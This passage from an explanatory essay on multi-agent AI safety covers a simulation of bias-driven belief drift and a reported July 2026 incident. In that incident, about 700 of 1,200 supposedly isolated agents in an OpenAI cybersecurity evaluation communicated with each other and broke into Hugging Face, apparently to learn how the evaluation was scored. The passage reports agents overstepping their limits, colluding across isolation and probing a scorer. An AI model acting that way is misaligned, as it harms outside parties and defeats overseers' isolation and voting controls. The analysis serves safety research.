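Small biases also add up. If each round raises a group's average belief in a claim by 0.005, a group that starts at 0.3 becomes certain after 140 rounds, whether or not the claim is true. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the population became confident of false claims, and changing which agents were connected made almost no difference. The simulation extrapolates from pairs of small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters). Stronger models, or agents that can look up evidence, may drift less. But if the bias is in the model, every copy has it, so limiting the number of hostile members does not protect the group.

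### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

A limit on the number of faulty copies is useful only if the copies tend to fail for separate reasons. Models already make many of the same accidental errors, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some evidence on whether they also take the same harmful actions.

During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the attack in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than steal the answers.

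Seven hundred of 1,200 agents is 58 percent, far above the third that Byzantine protocols can tolerate. If a system had drawn three of these agents at random to vote on whether to go ahead, those that joined would have held the majority 62 percent of the time. With 101 voters, they would have held it roughly 95 percent of the time.

The incident shows that developers cannot take isolation for granted. Partition voting and votes among separate runs both assume that the voters do not communicate, but here many agents communicated even though the design was meant to keep them apart. The incident also bears on the assumption that a bad copy can only vote, because agents that investigate how a scorer works might also investigate how a voter works.

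It is unclear from the incident why so many agents joined. Perhaps most would have done the same alone, because they had the same task and the same training. In that case, harmful behaviour was more likely than not, and a vote would make the outcome worse even if the agents were perfectly isolated. Alternatively, a few agents may have started and persuaded the rest, and isolation might have kept the number small. Drexler would expect limits on communication to help in the second case, and diverse models might help in both.

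The evaluation also does not provide an error rate. Its 1,200 agents could influence each other, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200, and other tasks might have produced no attack. About 500 agents did not join, which shows that the agents did not all behave alike, but some of them may never have had the opportunity, so not joining can't be counted as refusing. Joining an attack during an evaluation is also different from voting for a harmful answer, and the agents' apparent interest in the scoring is not evidence that they planned to deceive the people overseeing them. Repeating the evaluation with agents that really cannot communicate would show how many join on their own.
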